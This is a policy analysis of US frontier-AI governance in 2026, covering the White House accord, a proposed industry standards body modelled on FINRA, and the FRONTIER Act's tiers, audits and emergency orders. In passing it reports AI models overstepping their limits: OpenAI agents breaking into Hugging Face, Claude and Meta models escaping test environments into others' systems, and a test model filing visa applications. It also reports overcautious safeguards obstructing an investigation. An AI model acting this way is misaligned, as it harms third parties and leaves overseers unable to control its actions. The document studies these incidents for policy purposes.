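In another question, about the disagreement in June, the senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a weakness that a developer can fix, and both from a capability too dangerous to release. They also wanted officials to treat comparable developers the same way. Under such a rule, if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, the government would have had to restrict both models or neither.

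The senators also asked about officials' informal requests that a company change its model while the company faces possible export controls. They wanted to know the legal basis for these requests and how the government records them. Without a record, outsiders could not tell whether officials had asked the company to fix a security hole or to change the model's answers about politics.

The senators argue for predictability partly because of competition with China. If Washington can switch off an American model without notice, hospitals and foreign governments may choose a Chinese model that they can run themselves. The senators pointed out that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline, but this is weak evidence, since share prices rise for many reasons. They also mentioned that the company OpenAI's models broke into in July had to use a Chinese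 model to investigate, because the safeguards on American models interfered with the work. That example shows the harm overcautious safeguards can do, but it doesn't show that customers are leaving because of government restrictions. The general argument is still reasonable, since businesses avoid suppliers that might suddenly stop serving them.

### Attempts to obtain the framework

In August, Protect Democracy, a US advocacy group, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices. In a court filing that day, Protect Democracy (2026) said they had not given a substantive response.

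A week later, 28 organizations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from the Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have to withhold some parts for national security, but asks it to disclose the standards, requirements and general procedure. The groups warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and lead to regulatory capture.

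This is a fair compromise. The order requires a classified benchmark but does not classify the framework. The White House could publish the timetable, the appeal process and each agency's duties without revealing any test questions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were able to edit a draft, while some of their competitors can't read the final version.

The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner wrote about it in Lawfare.

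## The White House accord and the proposed industry standards body

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a short list of promises about how the companies would control their most advanced models. Trump posted the list on Truth Social, so it is public, unlike the August testing framework. The promises are general, but three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning an industry standards body that could fill in the details.

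Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

The document has two titles, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, explain that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI. On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to use the term.

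### The incidents behind the accord

The main cause of the accord was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later described how its agents had coordinated during the break-in.

On the day Trump and the executives met, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The story appeared while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was speaking at the company's developer conference (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

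Other signatories had similar problems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The industry was divided over how worried to be about AI. On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported him. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that Huang called the gloomiest predictions irresponsible and Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Amodei, Huang and Trump all signed the accord two weeks later. Their disagreement may explain why it is so short and general.

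### The four layers

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, gives much of the accord's text. Each company that trains and releases frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It looks at areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
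2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors. It also has to make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Companies listed on a stock exchange check their accounts in much the same way. Accountants keep the books, an internal team checks their work, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of the board oversees the process. But financial auditors apply detailed published standards, and a regulator inspects the larger audit firms. The AI companies' auditors would have no such standards or inspections, though some bills in Congress would license these auditors.

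At OpenAI, an internal team with real authority could have insisted on the stronger monitoring and isolation that EFF recommended. If executives had ignored the team, it could have gone to the board committee. Access to the committee is probably the most valuable safeguard, because in the reported failure, managers had heard the warnings and carried on.

None of the four layers deals with the theft of model weights. An auditor might examine how well a company protects them, but the accord doesn't require it.

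### What "morally binding" leaves out

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies announced no way of enforcing it. The accord has no deadline, and no regulator checks whether a company has set up the four layers. A company could put off hiring an auditor until 2028, limit what the auditor may see and keep the report secret without clearly breaking its terms.

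The accord also sets no pass mark. If a company's monitoring caught nine out of ten attempts by its models to leave a test environment, one auditor might call that good and another might call it alarming.

Trump told reporters that he had seen "tremendous self-policing" by developers. He said the authorities would catch people who used models for harm, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it would be the obvious agency to pursue a developer that falsely told customers outsiders had audited its controls.

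Courts may do some of the enforcement instead. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of violating a state computer crime law through the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying the models acted on their own. Anthropic warned potential investors in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits can make a careless company pay, but they usually begin after the damage, and a judge would interpret general laws rather than a security standard.

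In the accord, the signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Trump still opposes federal legislation.

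The sentence does not commit anyone to supporting a law, but it could help legislators. All six companies have now signed a statement calling the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". They would find it awkward to oppose a requirement for outside audits, though they could still object to the details of a bill.

### From Hassabis's essay to the Standards Authority

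The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Citing CNN, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to do this even before the alarm of early September.

The talks grew out of an essay that Hassabis published on 14 July. About a month earlier Amodei had suggested that the government supervise AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation, SiliconANGLE reported. Hassabis preferred a partnership. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body that the federal government would oversee and industry would mostly pay for. It would work like this:

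1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that passes the thresholds counts as frontier, whether it is open or closed and whatever country it comes from.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release, the same period as in the June executive order.
3. The body tests the model with help from federal agencies and national laboratories. The tests cover hacking, biological threats and signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
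4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the United States.

Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design them at first, but the body would later write its own secret tests. He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

He asked for much less on model security. Under his plan, developers would "be encouraged" to maintain strong internal cybersecurity and vet key staff. A model might one day have to pass a hacking test before it could be sold, but protecting its weights would remain voluntary.

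Covering open models would partly close a gap in the August framework. A compulsory test could stop American companies from offering a Chinese model that had failed it, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

Other executives, including Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised the essay's idea, Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before public release, and that the United States should lead a body that can limit access to models it considers too dangerous.

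Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was studying a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, would oversee the proposed body, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the plan stalled.

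OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body. Later that month, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information, that the companies intended to set it up without government oversight. The body would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

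The Standards Authority for Frontier AI was still a plan in the autumn of 2026. In late September, its name was tentative, the working group was considering candidates for chief executive, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. On 7 October, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* still treated its creation as something the government would probably allow.

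### How FINRA works and what the AI body would lack

Both Hassabis and the three companies took FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. It also licenses people who sell securities, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Member fees fund it.

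FINRA gets its power from federal law. Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to join. The SEC must approve most new FINRA rules, usually after asking for public comments. FINRA's staff inspect members' records, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm for violations. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
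|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary at first, with a compulsory test later | No legal duty to join |
| Federal supervision | SEC approves most rules | Yes, by an agency he does not name | None planned |
| Inspections | Staff examine members | Tests of models before release | Standards for tests, and certified outside auditors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | A model that fails could not be released, once the test is compulsory | Not set out |

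The planned body therefore resembles FINRA mainly in who funds it and who takes part. No federal agency would be able to reject a weak rule. Members might agree by contract to inspections and even fines, but any company that disliked the result could leave.

A broker that FINRA expels generally has to close, because the law requires membership. If the Standards Authority expelled an AI developer, the developer would lose a seal of approval and get some bad publicity, but it could legally keep selling the same models.

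Certifying auditors could give the Standards Authority some influence. The accord requires each signatory to use an outside auditor but doesn't define who is qualified. If companies and customers accepted only auditors certified by the Authority, its standards would matter even without a law. Certification would also create a conflict of interest, because the developers would be funding the body that decides who may audit them. An auditor with a reputation for harsh reports might worry about losing its certificate.

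Congress could have the proposed standards body supervised by an agency that knows more about AI security than the SEC, a financial regulator. Fortune described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them, but FERC has a similar role over the power grid's standards body.

### The Super Intelligence Force

A few days after the signing, the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to put the accord into practice and work out the government's wider role. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with fellow officials Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. Clayton has experience of supervising FINRA from his time as chairman of the SEC.

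The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the charter gives the task force 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Counting from the meeting, the deadline falls around 12 February 2027.

Task force members divided up some of the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force also decided to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology that people can use for good or harm; and "model control and accountability".

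In its main public statement by mid-October, the task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", slow reporting or inadequate repairs. The first case it dealt with involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force had issued no standards or rules, and members did not discuss any new ones at the October meeting.

The warning did not specify a penalty. The government has other tools, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. But a threat to use whatever power is available gives developers little idea of what security they need. An incident reporting system could help more, since officials would learn which controls fail in practice and could write standards to address those failures.

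The timing may favour the companies. If the Standards Authority opens in early 2027, it could publish its first rules before the government has decided whether to supervise it. Officials would then have to accept those rules or ask the companies to change a system they had just paid for.

### Who sets the standards and who sits on the board

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, wrote the October article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He thinks self-regulation can work, but that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves by their own definition. He expects the companies, if left alone, to focus on whether AI can develop itself, has dangerous skills in fields such as hacking and biology, and stays under control. National security officials would also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, and civil society groups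 might care more about leaks of personal data.

His solution is to give outsiders a formal role in choosing what to measure. A national laboratory such as Sandia, or a federally funded research centre, would bring in the security agencies' priorities. Civil society groups would nominate an organization to represent them on issues such as harm to children. Hospitals, banks and other businesses that use frontier models could join the standards body in a separate category, alongside government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the body rejected their advice, they could complain publicly or go to a government overseer.

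That right to complain is weaker than a vote. A hospital might know that a proposed incident rule would leave it waiting a week to hear about a break-in, but under Nguyen's plan it could only advise against the rule. How effective the right is would depend largely on whether the overseer could make the body reconsider.

FINRA gives outsiders more power, because public members must outnumber industry members on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that even this rule may not be enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest and the board's priorities may slowly move away from the public's. Hassabis wanted independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the standards body's board but did not propose a public majority.

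Industry funding raises a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded tester to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate the banks' own products, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Hassabis argues for industry funding because large-scale tests need expensive computing power and highly paid staff.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest splitting the costs. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering organization MLCommons, but would not fund the work of deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". This looks workable because writing definitions costs far less than running thousands of tests, so a government or charity could afford to fund that part.

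The standards body would need strong security of its own, because early access to every leading developer's models would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. If it kept copies of the weights, a thief could steal models from several companies in a single break-in. Its test results could also be sensitive, a problem FINRA has never had to deal with.

Companies now decide what to show evaluators, usually under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an independent body without guaranteed access could examine only what developers chose to show it. To guarantee access, the body would need a law or a contract that members could not easily cancel, since majority control of the board would not be enough.

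### Whether self-regulation is enough

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Speed is a good reason to let companies write the standards. The power grid's network monitoring rule took 31 months, whereas Hassabis wants new AI tests about every three months. Company engineers also see new problems first. If a group of developers learned that a model had escaped its test environment, they could agree on better isolation within a month, without waiting for Congress.

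Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, takes the opposite side in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. He wants to ensure that AI developers make decisions in the public interest. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, went further in an interview with NPR. He said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

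Events at OpenAI support the critics on this point. Some of its staff saw the danger, but according to the New York Times report, managers did not act on their warnings. Better standards would not have helped much if the same managers could have ignored them. The accord's board committee is meant to prevent this, but its members are still directors of a company racing its competitors.

The companies may also need the government for legal reasons. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If the leading developers used their own standards body to coordinate the slowdown that Hassabis described, rivals or prosecutors might challenge it. Government supervision would give the companies a better defence, which is one reason for them to return to their original plan.

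These positions are closer than they look. Hassabis expected voluntary testing to become compulsory, and the accord's signatories accepted that its steps might become law. The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Critics don't want to rely on promises while companies develop much more capable models, and supporters of self-regulation don't want Congress to set rules before anyone knows which tests work.

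### Fixed costs and smaller developers

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect, The Straits Times reported. Cohere competes with these companies, so both Gomez and the developers have their own interests in who writes the rules.

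Many security costs do not grow in proportion to a company's sales. If audits, monitoring and a security team cost a developer at least $20 million a year, that minimum would be 0.04 percent of sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year and 10 percent for one that sells $200 million. The same rule could be a minor expense for the larger company but keep the smaller one from training a frontier model.

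Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect most start-ups and universities. But a small company whose new model had just crossed the threshold would face the full cost and up to 30 days of review, under tests that its largest competitors had helped to design.

Lowering the security standard for small developers would be a poor remedy, because a stolen frontier model is equally dangerous whoever made it. The standards body could instead base its fees on revenue, let every developer use the shared testing tools that Nguyen and colleagues propose, and reserve board seats for smaller developers. Hassabis's open-source seats might go to some of them, but a company like Cohere that wants to sell closed models would need a seat of its own.

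## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026 three Republican and three Democratic members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would back federal oversight of frontier developers with fines and court orders. The June executive order and the September accord, by contrast, rely on voluntary cooperation. Under the bill, larger developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the largest would also have to hire government-licensed auditors. Congress has not passed the bill. By early December its main Democratic sponsor had written a revised version, and other members had proposed stricter bills.

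### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, grew out of a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was much broader. It also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that the risks of AI cross state lines and that a law needs bipartisan support to survive changes of government.

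The sponsors then spent seven weeks reworking the parts of the draft that fall under the Commerce Department, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. One change in the July bill gives every frontier developer some duties. The June draft used revenue alone to decide which developers it covered. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could therefore have trained a frontier model without any duties under the bill.

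### Three tiers of developer

The thresholds below come from the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each tier includes all the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
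| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Hire a licensed verification organization |

The LessWrong post estimates that about five companies are in the top tier.

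The July bill only partly closes the gap in the June draft, because a developer has to pass both financial thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report on its models, but it would not need a safety framework and so would have no duty to protect its weights.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill also directs the under secretary to take better algorithms into account, and those are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

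### The framework and the security of weights

A safety framework sets out how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon. The definition covers risks from how a developer stores, uses or sells a model, so poor protection against theft can count as a source of catastrophic risk.

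One item in the framework deals directly with theft. The developer has to explain how it uses cybersecurity "to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The bill doesn't specify which attackers these protections should stop or name any particular security control. The word "nonpublic" leaves out models whose weights anyone can download.

The Under Secretary could supply the missing detail, which could make the FRONTIER Act a real security baseline. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the official would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, after taking public comments, and then review them every year. The requirements would have to address every item in the framework, including the security of weights. For example, the Under Secretary could require every large developer to meet RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates,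 and very large developers to go further.

But the bill's section on frameworks never expressly requires a framework to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, although it lists what a framework must contain and sets fines for violating the section. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the minimum requirements as compulsory. A judge might well agree, since they would otherwise have little purpose, but a developer facing large fines would have good reason to dispute this. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by adding one sentence.

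The deadline is also tight. The new office would have 180 days to write its framework requirements, its rules for licensing auditors and its criteria for changes to models and frameworks. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that many building blocks for this kind of work already exist, including CAISI's testing and similar laws in several states. The Institute for Security and Technology replied that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and will take years to build. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, and an office in a hurry would probably start by copying what developers already do. It would then have to use the yearly reviews to make the requirements stricter.

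### Licensed verification organizations

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. One is a yearly audit of whether each large developer follows its own framework. The auditor would need relevant experience but not a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result.

A developer could pass this audit by making weak promises and keeping them. Very large developers would therefore also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private auditor, to judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. Fathom, a US non-profit, promoted this approach in the states before the bill appeared. It argues that the government should set the goal and let private experts decide how to test for it, because they can change their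 methods faster than an agency can.

To get a licence, an organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary's rules would require it to disclose its funding sources and to check its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

The developer would still choose and pay its own IVO. With only about five customers in the market, an IVO known for harsh reports could easily run out of work. To reduce the pressure to be lenient, the bill would require the IVO to send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't have it softened first. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer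 had failed to act on its advice.

Lawsuits would put little further pressure on IVOs, because the bill makes them almost immune. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and only with clear evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection might attract auditors to a risky new business, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

The bill's standard for acceptable risk is loose. A developer must reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 billion a year and has a 5 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year. An IVO that compared only these two totals could approve the model, although few people would accept a 1 in 20 chance of such a disaster every year. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting stricter minimum requirements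 for assessments.

The start date for verification is also uncertain. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one able to take on work. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never start. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has moved faster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that it gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will not have federal licences.

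### One developer, from release to a failed audit

Suppose the July bill became law on 1 March 2027. Alder, an imaginary start-up, then releases a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past 36 months, Alder has earned $30 million and spent $800 million on AI, so it is in the lowest tier. By the day of the release, it has to publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any risk assessments. Alder doesn't need permission to release the model, and no outsider has to test it first.

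A month later, Alder finds signs that somebody has copied the weights. The bill treats this as a critical safety incident, so Alder must report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the theft created an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Alder would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. The government can fine Alder for a late report but not for the poor security that let the thief in, because the company is still too small to need a framework.

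On 1 June 2028 Alder qualifies as a large developer, with $60 million in revenue and just over $1 billion in spending. It has 90 days, until 30 August, to register, publish a framework and hire an auditor. In the framework, Alder promises that two employees will approve every copy of the weights. The auditor later discovers that for 40 days one engineer could copy the weights alone.

Alder has broken its own framework, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, or $40 million for 40 days. That is two thirds of what the company earned in three years. The US attorney general could sue to collect it, as could a state attorney general who had signed up to receive developers' reports.

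If Alder had promised only "appropriate controls", the auditor might have found no violation. Without specific minimum requirements, the bill would reward companies for making vague promises.

A few years later Alder is one of the largest developers. It hires an IVO, which must report at least every six months. In its first report, the IVO finds that Alder's security would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, and recommends moving the weights to isolated machines.

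| Days after the report | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|
| 14 | Alder tells the IVO which repairs it has made or plans to make |
| 21 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether they are enough |
| 30 | Alder sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

Alder decides that isolated machines would cost too much. The bill requires the company to respond to the IVO but doesn't clearly require the company to make the repairs. The government could fine Alder for missing a deadline, withholding records or misleading officials, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a part of the bill about licensing IVOs and may refer only to the IVOs' own mistakes.

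A very large developer could therefore fail its assessment, disclose the failure publicly and carry on, provided that it had not broken its own framework and the danger was not imminent. Bad publicity might still deter it, but even where fines applied, they might not be enough on their own. A year of daily fines for one violation comes to $365 million, or 0.7 percent of the annual revenue of a $50 billion-a-year company.

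### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary decides provisionally that the risk exists, and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.
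3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Anyone who breaks an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

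An order could set security conditions, for instance by suspending a model until its developer moved the weights off vulnerable computers. It would also normally cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's answers. But it could do little about open models that people had already downloaded.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have been told more in June, when it had to withdraw two models within hours and without an explanation. The Commerce Department would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and, at a hearing, share its evidence. It would also have had to notify Congress within three days. But the bill lets courts block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and the official who runs the hearing may work for the Secretary who issued the order. A provisional order could keep a model offline for more than twice as long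 as the June restrictions, which lasted 18 days, before an ordinary legal challenge was possible.

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. This would block part of the informal licensing system that Conner described. But officials could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason. When Howard Lutnick lifted the June controls, he referred to "diversion risks", which sounds more like an export problem than an imminent catastrophe.

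### What would happen to state laws

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the bill covers laws already in force, although the bill would also bar states from enforcing such obligations. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

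A state law that only required developers to protect their weights might survive, because none of the three areas covers security itself. But the state would have trouble enforcing it, because it could no longer require outside audits or reports of theft.

The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would override a narrower range of laws but sets no end date. If the federal rules turned out to be weak, states would have to wait for Congress to act again.

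### Supporters and critics

The sponsors say the bill would place little burden on small companies. According to a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, applying the rules to companies that spend heavily on AI lets smaller firms build products instead of dealing with red tape. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws.

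Outside Congress, Londoño (2026) also makes the patchwork argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, saying that any federal framework must override state law because experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. This makes sense for paperwork, since a company that has just lost its weights shouldn't have to spend its first three days filling in a different form for each state. The argument is weaker against letting states require better security, because a company that met the strictest state's standard would usually satisfy the others too.

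OpenAI's position is close to the sponsors', but the company has asked for more in some respects. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the requirements OpenAI proposed in September, including independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, written notice when a model gets around security controls, and compulsory pre-release tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended). The July bill does not require any testing before release. OpenAI also backed four California bills under a strategy it calls reverse federalism, in which states build a common standard that Congress later adopts.

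Stanciuc notes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. But a compulsory test could delay OpenAI's own products, so OpenAI is asking for more than protection from state laws.

Opponents of the June draft focused on its effect on states' authority. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft disastrous. Its *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* argued that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

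In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups gave Senate leaders three minimum conditions for a federal law: binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The July bill meets the condition on audits, partly meets the one on standards through its minimum requirements for frameworks, and fails the one on states. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, signed the letter but also backed the FRONTIER Act, so it evidently thought the bill worth passing even though it wanted more.

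ARI would also introduce private auditors more slowly. The government would check developers itself at first, and hand the work to approved private bodies only if a healthy market develops. This would delay the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. But CAISI's staff and budget are too small for the job, so the government would need a much bigger agency from the start.

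ARI made a separate proposal on disclosure in October. Disclosure can reveal a developer's poor security, but it doesn't by itself make the developer improve it.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

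Both changes would weaken the government's position. Officials can revoke the licence of an evaluator that approves bad work. Without licensing, a developer could look for a friendly evaluator and the government would have little say. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

The court requirement is easier to defend, especially after Anthropic's models went offline in June. A judge would have asked for evidence first. But if a model were helping attackers break into hospitals, even a two-day delay for legal argument could be harmful. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act first and requiring a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

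Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web.

### Stricter bills and the hazard-level framework

The politics of preemption changed in the autumn. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would set minimum requirements and let states impose stricter ones. It would also add a new category of catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor on its own (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*). In early December Obernolte was still talking with Trahan but had not formally joined the new version.

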